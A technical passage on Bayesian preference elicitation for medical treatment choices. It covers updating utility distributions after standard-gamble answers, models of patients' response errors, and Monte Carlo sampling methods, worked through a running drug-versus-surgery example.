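Chajewska and colleagues replace it with another joint normal distribution. After an answer about x, the system

1. computes the mean and variance of the truncated distribution of u(x);
2. replaces that distribution with an ordinary normal one that has the same mean and variance;
3. keeps the linear relation between u(x) and the other utilities, including the spread around it;
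4. combines the two into a new joint normal distribution, which serves as the prior for the next query.

In the example, the new joint distribution has means of 0.790 and 0.652, standard deviations of 0.074 and 0.171, and a covariance of 0.8 × 0.0055 = 0.0044. After one answer, these means, variances and covariance are exact, and only the normal shape is an approximation. Li and Zhu likewise note that their first update gives exact means and variances, while later updates are approximate because they treat a non-normal starting distribution as normal.

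The error can be small when the next query is about a different outcome. Suppose the system now offers y for sure against a gamble with p = 0.6, and the patient takes the gamble. The refitted distribution gives this answer a probability of 0.381, and updating on it lowers the mean of u(x) from 0.790 to 0.764. Numerical integration over the exact posterior gives 0.383 and 0.766. Chajewska and colleagues did not test the approximation for correlated outcomes on real patients. Their database was too small to estimate correlations reliably, so their experiments treated the utilities as uncorrelated.

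Matching the mean and variance gives the normal distribution closest to the exact one under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the gap between an exact distribution and an approximation. The divergence is the average, over the exact distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the exact density to the approximate one. *Expectation Propagation for t-Exponential Family Using Q-Algebra* (2017) explains that the approximation in an exponential family that minimises this divergence is the one with matching moments. The normal distributions are an exponential family, and their moments to match are the mean and the variance. Absorbing one observation at a time and refitting after each is called assumed-density filtering.

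But this measure becomes very large if the approximation gives almost no probability to possible values, and it penalises probability on impossible values much less. *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models* (2024) describes the resulting fit as tending to cover every region where the exact distribution has some probability. The refitted normal for u(x) therefore puts 11% of its probability below 0.7, which the patient has just ruled out, including 3% below 0.65, where surgery would be better. The exact posterior puts no probability below 0.7, so the drug is certainly the right choice. Chajewska and colleagues use the refitted distribution to compare possible queries, but they always compute the expected loss, which determines when they stop asking, from the exact posterior. That seems sensible, because a poor approximation then leads to an inefficient question or two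 but doesn't distort the system's estimate of how safe its recommendation is.

If the prior is a mixture of groups, the system refits each group's distribution in the same way and updates the groups' weights by Bayes' rule. The two equally large groups from before have means of 0.47 and 0.73 and standard deviations of 0.075. At p = 0.7, the probability of choosing x for sure over the gamble is 0.001 for a member of the lower group and 0.655 for a member of the upper group. If the patient chooses x, the upper group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.998. If the patient chooses the gamble, the weights become 0.74 for the lower group and 0.26 for the upper group. The lower group's own distribution then hardly changes, while the upper group's mean falls from 0.73 to 0.65. The mean of u(x) across both groups becomes 0.516, compared with 0.536 after the same answer when the prior is a single normal distribution.

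Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, suggests keeping the truncated pieces and refitting only when there are too many to handle. In his model people sometimes err, so an answer lowers the weight of the disfavoured side without deleting it, and every update doubles the number of pieces. If answers are error-free, the disfavoured side disappears and the number of pieces doesn't grow. He also considers a mixture of uniform distributions, which avoids the problem of shape because a uniform distribution cut at p is still uniform, but describes the population more crudely.

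### A second query about the same outcome

The refitted normal does worse when the system asks about the same outcome again. Suppose the patient takes the gamble at p = 0.7, and the system then offers it at p = 0.6. The exact method truncates the original prior a second time, while the refitting method truncates the refitted normal, which has mean 0.536 and standard deviation 0.109.

| | Exact truncation | Refitted normal |
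|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking x at p = 0.6 | 0.331 | 0.279 |
| Mean and standard deviation if the patient takes x | 0.648, 0.029 | 0.668, 0.055 |
| Mean and standard deviation if the patient takes the gamble | 0.480, 0.090 | 0.485, 0.078 |

The two methods roughly agree if the patient takes the gamble again, but lead to different treatments if the patient takes x. In that case, the two answers show that u(x) is between 0.6 and 0.7. The prior slopes gently downwards over that interval, so the exact mean is slightly below the midpoint of 0.65, and the drug is worth 0.7185, slightly less than surgery at 0.72. The refitted normal does not preserve the upper limit of 0.7. After the second cut, 24% of its probability is above that limit, which raises the mean to 0.668 and the drug's value to 0.734, making the drug look better than surgery.

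The wrong recommendation would lower this patient's expected utility by only about 0.0015, because the treatments are almost equally good near u(x) = 0.65. The error in the standard deviation is more serious. The refitted distribution is almost twice as wide as the exact one, so a system that relied on it might keep asking about x long after the answers had stopped being useful.

Refitting after the first answer also makes the order of the answers matter. If the same patient had first taken x at 0.6 and then the gamble at 0.7, the exact posterior would not change, and its mean would still be 0.648. But the refitted mean would be 0.635 instead of 0.668, and the system would recommend surgery.

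Repeated queries can also make the system too confident. If the patient takes the gamble at 0.7 and the system asks the same question again, an error-free second answer adds no information. But the refitted normal still has some probability above 0.7, so the system cuts that part off again, which lowers the mean from 0.536 to 0.521 and the standard deviation from 0.109 to 0.096.

Expectation propagation reduces these problems by revisiting earlier answers. *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) describes it as representing each observation by its own normal-shaped factor. The system removes one factor, applies the exact cut for that answer to the remaining distribution, fits a new normal and calculates a new factor from the result. It cycles through all the answers until the factors converge. For the two answers that place u(x) between 0.6 and 0.7, the resulting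 mean is accurate to within 0.001, but the standard deviation is still about a sixth too large. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) attributes errors of this kind to the normal curve's infinite tails, which always leave some probability outside the permitted region, and finds that redundant constraints make the errors worse. A series of queries that only confirm what an earlier answer implied would add redundant constraints.

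If every query has been about a single outcome x, the exact posterior for u(x) depends on only four numbers: the prior mean, the prior standard deviation, the highest p at which the patient took x, and the lowest p at which the patient took the gamble. The means and variances of correlated outcomes follow from those of u(x) through the linear relation. A system can therefore put off refitting the normal distribution until it asks about a second outcome.

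Exact truncation cannot handle contradictory answers, a weakness that refitting hides. Suppose a patient takes x for sure at p = 0.7 and later takes the gamble at p = 0.6. No utility is both above 0.7 and below 0.6, so the exact method gives the second answer probability zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The refitted normal gives that answer a probability of 0.005, so the update can still be computed, and it moves the mean of u(x) from 0.790 to 0.577. This is hardly better, because it treats the later answer as certain and nearly discards the earlier one, although either could be the mistake.

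## Allowing for mistaken answers

Suppose a patient's true utility for condition x is 0.6, so surgery is the better treatment. The system offers a gamble with p = 0.7, and the patient misreads the question and takes x for sure. An update that assumes answers are free of error removes all utilities below 0.7, including the true value, and the system recommends the drug. The patient loses 0.04 in expected utility (0.68 against 0.72).

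Later answers can't restore the excluded values. If the patient then correctly takes the gamble at p = 0.75, the system places u(x) between 0.70 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.014, even though the true value is below 0.70.

To avoid this, the system needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for every possible true utility. The examples below use the running prior (mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.15) and a query at p = 0.7.

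### A fixed error rate

The simplest response model gives every query the same chance of a wrong answer. Boutilier allows two rates. The false positive rate f₁ is the probability that someone takes x for sure when u(x) is below p, and the false negative rate f₂ is the probability that someone takes the gamble when u(x) is above p. If the patient takes x for sure, Bayes' rule gives

posterior(u) = prior(u) × f₁ / P(sure) for u below p,

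posterior(u) = prior(u) × (1 − f₂) / P(sure) for u above p,

P(sure) = f₁ × Φ(z) + (1 − f₂) × (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (p − μ)/σ as before.

With both rates at 0.1, P(sure) is 0.1 × 0.7475 + 0.9 × 0.2525 = 0.302. The part of the curve above 0.7 contributes 0.227 of this, so its posterior weight is 0.227/0.302 = 0.752. Each part keeps its shape, so the posterior is a weighted mix of the two truncated normals from the error-free case, and its mean is

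0.752 × 0.790 + 0.248 × 0.536 = 0.727.

The mean was 0.790 when answers were assumed to be error-free. With mistakes allowed for, the standard deviation is 0.138, only slightly below the prior's 0.15, because the probability is now split between values well above and well below 0.7.

The posterior formula printed in Boutilier's paper attaches the two rates to the wrong sides of the cut, so an implementation should follow his definitions of the rates instead. Used as printed, the formula would lower the mean to 0.545 after a patient preferred getting x for sure to taking the gamble.

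Economists call this kind of mistake a tremble. In one version, which *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) traces to Harless and Camerer (1994), a person usually picks the best option but sometimes picks at random. With two options, half of the random picks are right, so someone who trembles 20% of the time errs 10% of the time. The model suits mistakes unrelated to the person's preferences, such as pressing the wrong button. But it implies that a patient with u(x) = 0.69 is no more likely to err at p = 0.7 than a patient with u(x) = 0.2, which is hard to believe. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) cites work from 2002 in which the tremble model failed to explain experimental data.

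### Errors that are likelier near indifference

Suppose instead that the patient has only a rough sense of how good x would be. On each query the patient compares p with u(x) plus a random error, which has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then

P(sure given u) = Φ((u − p)/s).

This is the probit model. A patient whose u(x) equals p chooses each option half the time. The chance of a wrong answer falls to 16% when u(x) is s away from p and to 2% when it is 2s away.

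The update follows from the rule for correlated outcomes. Call the patient's momentary impression v = u(x) + error. Its variance is σ² + s², and the answer cuts the distribution of v at p. The estimate of u(x) then moves along the line that predicts u(x) from v, which has slope σ²/(σ² + s²). Writing τ = √(σ² + s²) and z = (p − μ)/τ, we get:

| | Patient takes x for sure | Patient takes the gamble |
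|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 1 − Φ(z) | Φ(z) |
| h | φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) | φ(z) / Φ(z) |
| New mean | μ + (σ²/τ)h | μ − (σ²/τ)h |
| New variance | σ² − (σ⁴/τ²)h(h − z) | σ² − (σ⁴/τ²)h(h + z) |

With s = 0.1, τ is 0.180 and z is 0.555. If the patient takes x, h is 1.181, so the new mean is 0.6 + 0.1248 × 1.181 = 0.747 and the new standard deviation is 0.105. When s = 0, the formulas reduce to the error-free ones.

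Averaged over the prior, a patient with s = 0.1 answers this query wrongly about 16% of the time, more than the 10% assumed above. The answer still moves the mean further under the probit model, to 0.747 rather than the fixed-rate model's 0.727, because most of the wrong answers come from patients whose utility is just on the other side of 0.7. The probit model leaves a 0.5% chance that u(x) is below 0.5, compared with 8% under the fixed-rate model.

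This probit model belongs to a family, which also includes the logit, that *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes as the most widely used in research on risky choice. The paper analyses a well-known problem with these models. Under the standard utility formulas for money, if two people have equally noisy choices, the more risk-averse one can choose the risky option more often. In a standard gamble query with the endpoints fixed at 0 and 1, this can't happen if both people have the same s, because Φ((u − p)/s) always increases with u. It can happen if their values of s differ.

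The logit replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, so the probability of taking x becomes 1/(1 + exp(−(u − p)/k)) for some scale k. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, derive the logit by adding a separate error to the expected utility of each option. Their error distribution has slightly heavier tails than the normal, which allows for more aberrant choices. With the probit, however, the mean and variance above are exact and need no numerical integration.

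### A stated indifference probability

Some systems ask the patient to name the indifference probability. If the stated value m is u(x) plus a normal error with standard deviation t, the posterior is

new mean = μ + (σ²/(σ² + t²)) × (m − μ),

new variance = σ²t²/(σ² + t²).

If a patient states 0.7 with t = 0.1, the mean moves 0.0225/0.0325 = 69% of the way from 0.6 to 0.7, to 0.669, and the standard deviation falls to 0.083. This mean is lower than the others because the patient has said u(x) is about 0.7, whereas taking x at p = 0.7 suggests u(x) is above 0.7.

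The posterior is exactly normal, so the system doesn't need to refit anything and the order of the answers doesn't matter. Boutilier mentions in a footnote that some kinds of query allow such updates, which he compares to the Kalman filter (an algorithm for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements), but standard gamble choices do not. The disadvantage is that people find the question harder, as Hui and Boutilier argued.

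It is also unclear where the error should enter the model. Eliashberg and Hauser (1985), in *A Measurement Error Approach for Modeling Consumer Risk Preference*, consider someone replacing a heating system with one that could save between $200 and $1,200 a year. They assume that the utility of saving x dollars is ((x − 200)/1000)^r, where r describes the person's attitude to risk. The consumer in their example states indifference probabilities for nine amounts, and solving for r gives a different value each time, ranging from 0.46 to 0.56. They treat r as varying randomly from question to question. With a typical r of 0.5, an error of 0.03 in r changes the stated probability by about 0.022 for a saving of $300 but only 0.003 for one of $1,100. A constant t would therefore be wrong for this consumer. A normal error is also a problem near 0 and 1, because it allows impossible probabilities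 such as 1.05.

### Comparing the models

The table shows the result of an answer at 0.7 under each model. The last column gives the probability that u(x) is below 0.65, in which case surgery would be better.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Drug's expected utility | Chance that surgery is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.680 | 63% |
| x for sure, no errors | 0.790 | 0.074 | 0.832 | 0% |
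| x for sure, 10% error rate | 0.727 | 0.138 | 0.782 | 21% |
| x for sure, probit with s = 0.1 | 0.747 | 0.105 | 0.798 | 17% |
| States 0.7, error 0.1 | 0.669 | 0.083 | 0.735 | 41% |

All four answers favour the drug over surgery at 0.72, but only the error-free model treats the question as settled.

The two models for yes-or-no answers differ most when a patient's answers conflict. Suppose the patient takes x for sure at p = 0.7 and later takes the gamble at p = 0.6. Exact truncation could not accommodate both answers. With a fixed error rate of 10%, a value below 0.6 or above 0.7 requires one mistake, while a value in between requires two. The interval from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore has only 3.5% of the probability, and the posterior has a peak on either side of it. With the probit model and s = 0.1, the interval has about half the probability, and the posterior has a single peak, with mean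 0.638 and standard deviation 0.073. The probit result seems more natural here, since a patient who wavers between 0.6 and 0.7 is probably close to indifferent there.

The probit does badly with slips far from indifference. If u(x) is 0.3, it gives the choice of x at p = 0.7 a probability of about 0.00003, so one wrong click does almost as much harm as in the error-free model. Designers can protect against this by combining the two models:

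P(sure given u) = e + (1 − 2e) × Φ((u − p)/s).

Here e is a small rate of pure slips. With e = 0.02 and s = 0.1, taking x at 0.7 gives a mean of 0.737, slightly below the probit's 0.747. However, every answer now has a probability of at least 2%.

Closeness to indifference also doesn't explain all mistakes. In data on choices between payments at different times, *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) finds that people changed their answer to a repeated problem about 5% of the time when the options were easiest to compare and about four times as often when they were hardest. Where the study could measure the difference in value directly, difficulty still mattered after allowing for that difference. A system might therefore use a larger s for a condition that is hard to imagine, even if p is equally far from the expected utility. None of these models corrects for mistakes that are all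 in the same direction, such as consistently exaggerating a small risk of death.

### Estimating the error rate

Designers can estimate a fixed error rate by asking the same query twice. If a person with a stable preference errs independently each time with probability e, the two answers differ when exactly one is wrong, so

share of changed answers = 2e(1 − e).

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, use this rule for choices between gambles. If people change 32% of their answers, e is 0.2, and if they change 18%, e is 0.1. The estimate is imprecise in small samples. For example, 9 changes in 50 pairs give an e between about 0.07 and 0.14, within one standard error either way. One patient will never answer enough repeated queries to estimate e, so it has to be estimated from earlier patients' answers.

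The pattern of changes in a person's answers can also separate mistakes from unusual preferences. Birnbaum and Bahra imagine two people who each face a pair of equivalent problems 20 times. In each problem, one gamble is better whatever the person's attitude to risk. "Jane" chooses the worse gamble in 13 of her 40 choices and "Joe" in 12 of his. Jane's two answers disagree in 9 of the 20 pairs, which implies an error rate of 0.34. At that rate, someone who preferred the better gamble would choose the worse one twice in about 2 pairs, and Jane does so in 2. Joe's answers disagree in only 4 pairs, which implies an error rate of 0.11. At that rate, someone who preferred the better gamble would almost never choose the worse one twice, but Joe does so in 4 pairs. Mistakes alone therefore don't explain Joe's choices, even though he chooses the worse gamble less often than Jane.

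Under the probit model, the share of changed answers is 50% for someone exactly indifferent and 27% for someone whose utility is one s from p. Repeats at a single p can't separate a large s from a utility close to p, so the designers need queries at several values of p. Chen and Liu estimate the utility curve and error scale together, choosing those that make the observed choices most probable. They require the curve to rise and to flatten out as the amounts increase, which helps when there are few choices. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, use a logistic error and estimate all respondents' preferences at once, with a truncated normal distribution describing how those preferences vary. This pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. The calculation is easier for stated probabilities because the difference between two statements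 has variance 2t². If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.14, t is about 0.10.

Mistakes can also be found by checking whether answers to different questions are consistent. In *Toward Improved Methods for Measurement of Utility*, Lenert, Sturley and Rupnow (2003) used a computer program to find people who rated a more impaired state of health above a less impaired one, and to prompt them to reconsider. This error occurred in 17% of ratings. People who made only one or two such errors had a 75% chance of correcting them. The check misses mistakes that leave the states in the right order, so it can't measure the full error rate.

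When a question is repeated after a long gap, some changed answers will reflect real changes in preference. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents to an American survey gave a different answer about their willingness to take financial risks in 2009 than in 2007, but the financial crisis came between the two interviews. Counting every change as a mistake would make e about 0.29, if the fixed-rate formula applied to a question with four possible answers. Real changes are less likely over a shorter gap. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* found that direct ratings of the outcomes of air pollution policies were quite stable over two weeks.

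People may also improve with practice, in which case an error rate estimated from first attempts would be too high for later ones. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants became more consistent as they saw the same choices again, without any feedback. It suggests relying on the last answer to each repeated problem.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

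The same answer can lead to different treatments depending on the assumed rate. If the patient takes x at p = 0.7, the fixed-rate model gives the following results.

| Assumed error rate | Probability that u(x) is above 0.7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.790 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.775 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.727 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.682 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.648 |

The drug is the better choice when the mean is above 0.65, so the system recommends it for any error rate below about 0.29. At a rate of 0.3 the system would still recommend surgery, and at 0.5 the answer would carry no information.

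Assuming too low an error rate makes the system overconfident. If it assumes 2% when the true rate is 20%, one answer will make it 94% sure that u(x) is above 0.7, when it should be 57% sure. A second independent answer of the same kind will make it 99.9% sure instead of 84%. Assuming too high a rate mainly wastes the patient's time. To be at least 90% sure, the system would need one answer if it assumed 2%, but three in agreement if it assumed 20%. Since a wrong treatment is usually worse than two more questions, designers who are unsure of the rate should probably assume a higher one. Boutilier used 3% in his experiments, which would be too low for many patients.

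### Asking the same query again

If errors are independent, repeating a query can catch mistaken answers with little effort. With a 10% error rate, each answer of x for sure multiplies the odds that u(x) is above p by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The prior odds at p = 0.7 are 0.2525/0.7475, or 0.338. One such answer raises them to 3.04, a probability of 0.752, and a second raises them to 27.4, a probability of 0.965. If the patient takes the gamble the second time, the two answers cancel and the system returns to its prior.

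With a fixed error rate, repeating the same answer can move the mean toward the error-free value of 0.790 but never past it. In the probit model with s = 0.1, two answers of x for sure are enough to give a mean of 0.792, because a patient whose utility for x is only slightly above 0.7 would often have given two different answers.

But the errors may well not be independent. A patient who has misunderstood the gamble will probably misunderstand it again, and others remember their first answer. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) considers respondents who think about a question the first time and then copy their answer, to save effort or to look consistent. If half of all patients do this, the second answer raises the weight on utilities above 0.7 from 0.752 to only 0.84, instead of 0.965. If everyone does it, the second answer adds nothing. Copying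 also leads the designers to underestimate the error rate, because they will see few changed answers.

Some people change their answer on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants to choose between gambles for money. When they repeated questions three times in a row, and said so in advance, 71% of participants changed their answer to at least one. Most of them said afterwards that they did this deliberately, often to hedge, and 29% of participants paid at least once to let a coin decide. Almost all of this happened on questions where neither option was clearly better. Using the formula 2e(1 − e) would mean treating these changes as mistakes. Expected utility theory also can't explain a preference for the coin, because it implies that a mixture of two options is never better than the better of the two.

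Separating repeated questions makes it harder for people to copy their earlier answers. In their second study, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other choices between two presentations of the same problem, far too many for a patient. Even then, researchers disagree about what repeated choices show. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, object that Birnbaum's tests of whether such choices are independent have unknown false-alarm rates.

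Different queries can share an error too. If a patient feels unusually gloomy about x today, every answer about x will be too low, whatever p the system offers. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* illustrates the problem with 80 simulated comparisons between room temperatures, where each temperature had one random error that affected every comparison involving it. A model with one error per temperature did better than a model that treated the errors as independent, which fitted the noise, got the utility curve wrong and underestimated the uncertainty.

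The same correction works for stated probabilities. If two statements have errors with standard deviation 0.1 and correlation 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.009, compared with 0.005 for independent errors and 0.010 for a single statement. It is then hardly worth asking for a second statement on the same day.

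## Monte Carlo methods for the update

A Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by averaging over random draws. Here each draw is a utility the patient might have for condition x, or a set of utilities if the decision has several uncertain outcomes. The patient's answers determine how much weight, if any, each draw gets.

### When the formulas run out

The truncation formulas generally stop sufficing once the patient has answered queries about several correlated outcomes, even if no answer is mistaken.

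If a person answers wrongly at a fixed rate, each answer can double the number of truncated pieces. Boutilier notes that there may be 2^t pieces after t queries, which is 1,024 after ten queries and over a million after twenty. This worst case arises when every query is about a different outcome. Ten queries about x alone divide its range into at most 11 intervals, so a system that merges the pieces on each interval can still use formulas.

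The probit model avoids separate pieces, but its exact posterior is still hard to use. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that a normal prior and probit answers give a skew-normal posterior, which resembles a normal distribution but can be asymmetric. The proof covers comparisons with a fixed threshold, such as standard gamble answers. However, the posterior's formula contains a multivariate normal probability with one dimension per answer, and the paper uses sampling to compute means and intervals.

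Expected loss is hard to compute even when the posterior is simple. An exact calculation requires finding the region of utilities where each option is best, which Chajewska and colleagues consider impractical. Instead, they draw utility functions from the posterior, find the best strategy for each one, and average the losses from following the current recommendation. Suppose the patient chooses x for sure over the gamble at p = 0.7, and the system, assuming a 10% error rate, recommends the drug. If a draw gives u(x) = 0.5, the best strategy has an expected utility of 0.72 and the drug has 0.60, so the loss is 0.12. A draw of 0.8 gives no loss. The average loss over the posterior is about 0.023.

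### Discarding draws that contradict the answers

Rejection sampling is the simplest method:

1. Draw a value of u(x) from the prior.
2. Discard it if it contradicts any of the patient's answers.
3. Repeat many times, and treat the values that remain as draws from the posterior.

The prior in the running example has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.15. If the patient takes x for sure at p = 0.7, about 2,525 of 10,000 draws remain, and they average about 0.790, as the formula predicts. The standard error of this average is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of remaining draws, or 0.074/√2,525 ≈ 0.0015. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

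With several outcomes, each draw is a complete set of utilities. For example, the utility of y, the condition somewhat worse than x, has a correlation of 0.6 with u(x). The system draws u(x) first, then draws u(y) from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 + 0.8 × (u(x) − 0.6) and standard deviation 0.16. If the patient also takes the gamble when offered y against p = 0.6, about 970 of the 10,000 pairs fit both answers. Their average u(x) is about 0.766, which agrees with the earlier numerical integration. The standard error is about 0.002, no smaller than the error from refitting a normal distribution, which gave 0.764. Unlike the refitting error, the sampling error will shrink with more draws.

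Rejection sampling becomes wasteful as answers accumulate. If each of ten answers rules out half of the remaining probability, only about 10 of 10,000 draws are left. The standard error of the estimated posterior mean is then almost a third of the posterior standard deviation. If two answers contradict each other, no draws remain.

### Weighting the draws

If answers may be mistaken, no answer rules out a draw completely, so the system can keep every draw and change its weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

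1. Draw 10,000 values from the prior and give each a weight of 1.
2. After each answer, multiply every draw's weight by the probability of that answer if the draw were the patient's true utility.
3. Estimate any quantity by its weighted average over the draws.

If the person chooses x for sure at p = 0.7 and the error rate is 10%, each of the roughly 2,525 draws above 0.7 gets a weight of 0.9, and each of the rest gets 0.1. The weighted average of u(x) is about 0.727, as before. Changing the response model only changes the weights. For the probit with s = 0.1, a draw u gets the weight Φ((u − 0.7)/0.1), and the average becomes 0.747.

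Unequal weights make the draws less informative, because a few of them can dominate the average. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as useful:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the fixed-rate model this is

(2,525 × 0.9 + 7,475 × 0.1)² / (2,525 × 0.81 + 7,475 × 0.01) ≈ 4,300.

The probit weights give an effective sample size of about 4,600. Suppose instead that the patient answers ten queries about ten uncorrelated outcomes, with each query set at the prior median of that outcome's utility. With a 10% error rate, each answer reduces the effective sample size to 61% of its previous value, leaving about 70 after ten answers. This is more than the 10 draws left by rejection, but still too few for most purposes.

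The effective sample size measures how even the weights are, not how much the system has learned. If the patient takes x at 0.7 and later takes the gamble at 0.6, the effective sample size rises from 4,300 to about 8,050, because the second answer largely cancels the first answer's effect on the weights.

The system can draw from a distribution other than the prior if it starts each draw with a weight equal to the prior density divided by the density of that distribution. Abbasnejad (2017), in *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning*, derives a distribution designed to identify the best action with few draws. In the drug-or-surgery decision, it makes sense to draw values of u(x) near 0.65 less often, because the two treatments are then almost equally good and these values hardly affect the comparison. In simulations of a power plant, Abbasnejad's distribution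 needed only a small fraction of the draws to identify the best action as often as ordinary sampling did. With 100 dimensions, it sometimes found the best action, while ordinary sampling never did. The utilities in those simulations were known and the state of the plant was uncertain, but the thesis also extends the method to uncertain utilities.

### Resampling with small moves

A system that keeps multiplying weights will eventually have most of the weight on a few draws. It can replace the draws before that happens, often when the effective sample size falls below half the number of draws:

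1. Draw 10,000 values from the current set, with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Reset all the weights to 1.
3. Propose a small random change to each value.
4. Compute the ratio of the posterior density at the new value to the density at the old one, using the prior and all the answers so far. Accept the change if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with probability equal to the ratio.
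5. Return to weighting when the next answer arrives.

In the running example with a 10% error rate, the effective sample size of 4,300 is already below the threshold of 5,000. Resampling makes about three copies, on average, of each draw above 0.7 and keeps about a third of the draws below it. The copies would stay identical without the small changes, and after several rounds the whole set might consist of copies of a few original draws.

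Suppose the system proposes moving a copy from 0.72 to 0.68. The prior density is 1.195 times as high at 0.68, but the patient's answer is a ninth as probable there. The ratio is 1.195/9 = 0.13, so the system accepts the move 13% of the time, and it always accepts the reverse move.

This procedure is a form of sequential Monte Carlo. *Adaptive Tuning Of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Within Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) compares four kinds of move on yes-or-no data with a normal prior. Its samplers start from a normal approximation fitted by expectation propagation instead of from the prior, so the draws begin closer to the posterior.

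Some evidence also supports renewing the draws often. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) fitted a distribution to random draws of a user's preferences after each answer. One version used a single large batch of draws. The other used a smaller batch, updated the distribution, drew again from the result, and repeated this several times. The second version needed more computation but yielded more information about preferences from the same number of answers, on both simulated users and film ratings. The questions were about items and their attributes, not gambles.

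### Sampling one utility at a time

Markov chain sampling changes the current set of utilities step by step, so that over a long run each region of possible utilities appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Gibbs sampling redraws one utility at a time from its distribution given the others. This suits a joint normal prior with error-free answers, because that distribution is then a truncated normal.

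1. Start with any set of utilities that satisfies all the answers.
2. Choose one outcome and compute the normal distribution of its utility given the current values of the others.
3. Cut that distribution at the bounds from the patient's answers about the outcome, and draw a new value from what remains.
4. Do the same for each of the other outcomes, then record the whole set.
5. Repeat many times, discard the early sets, which still depend on the starting point, and average the rest.

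Suppose again that the patient has chosen x for sure over the gamble at 0.7, and the gamble at 0.6 over y for sure, and that the chain starts at u(x) = 0.75 and u(y) = 0.5. Given u(y) = 0.5, u(x) has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.12, and the sampler draws from the part above 0.7. If it draws 0.76, u(y) then has mean 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.628 and standard deviation 0.16, and the sampler draws from the part below 0.6. To draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, cut at μ + Aσ and μ + Bσ, the sampler picks a number v uniformly between Φ(A) and Φ(B) and computes μ + σΦ⁻¹(v).

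Every set satisfies every answer, so none has to be discarded, however many answers there are. The disadvantage is that each set resembles the previous one. For two utilities with correlation r and no cuts, successive values of u(x) have correlation r². In that case, 10,000 cycles estimate the mean of u(x) about as precisely as 4,700 independent draws when r = 0.6, but only about as precisely as 100 when r = 0.99. Redrawing strongly correlated utilities together helps. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) draws from truncated normals by elliptical slice sampling, which changes all the variables at once.

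The probit model needs one more step, because the patient's momentary impression behind each answer is also unknown. Given u(x), the sampler draws each impression from a normal distribution truncated at p. It then draws u(x) from its normal posterior, treating the impressions as stated indifference probabilities. Alternating between these two draws produces samples from the posterior without any new formulas.

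### Fitting normals to the draws

A system may prefer to store a few means and variances instead of thousands of draws. Boutilier describes drawing from the truncated pieces and fitting a new mixture of normals with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which the designers may already have used to build the prior. The steps are:

1. Take equally weighted draws from the current posterior, resampling them first if they have unequal weights.
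2. Choose how many normal distributions to fit, and guess their means, covariances and shares.
3. Run the algorithm on the draws until its estimates settle, and use the resulting mixture as the prior for the next query.

The number of normals used to approximate the updated distribution affects the accuracy of the result. After the answer at 0.7 with a 10% error rate, the probability that surgery is better is 21%. A single normal with the correct mean and standard deviation gives 29%, while two normals with the means, standard deviations and weights of the two truncated pieces give 23%.

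Refitting takes a lot of computation. A faster way to reduce the number of pieces is to delete those with low weight. In the example of ten uncorrelated outcomes, only 56 of the 1,024 pieces involve two mistakes or fewer, and together they have 93% of the probability. Boutilier warns that deletion can remove important parts of the distribution. Each of the other 968 pieces is improbable, but there is a 7% chance that the patient's true utilities are in one of them.

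### Recognising a failed run

Sampling software should report the effective sample size with every estimate, because it returns an estimate even when the sample is too poor to give a useful one. If only 70 of 10,000 draws are effective, the standard error of a posterior mean is about 12% of the posterior standard deviation, and an estimate of a small probability could be far off. The usual remedy is resampling with small moves, but the system can also draw from a rough approximation to the posterior and weight the draws to correct for the difference. The approximation should be wider than the posterior, because a narrower one will occasionally produce a draw with a very large weight.

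Another warning sign is a result that changes with the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. Suppose the patient chooses x at 0.6 and the gamble at 0.7, and the system assumes no errors. The exact mean is 0.648, below the threshold of 0.65, so surgery is slightly better. With only 100 draws left after rejection, the system would recommend the drug in about one run in four. With 1,000 left, it would do so in about one in fifty. More draws would reduce this error further but may not be worth the wait here, since the wrong choice lowers expected utility by only 0.0015.

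*Adaptive Tuning Of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Within Sequential Monte Carlo* runs its samplers 40 times to show how much the estimates vary. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) instead uses 2,000 draws with a fixed seed for both methods it compares, so that neither benefits from extra randomness. A fixed seed is useful for such comparisons, but it hides the instability that repeated runs would show.

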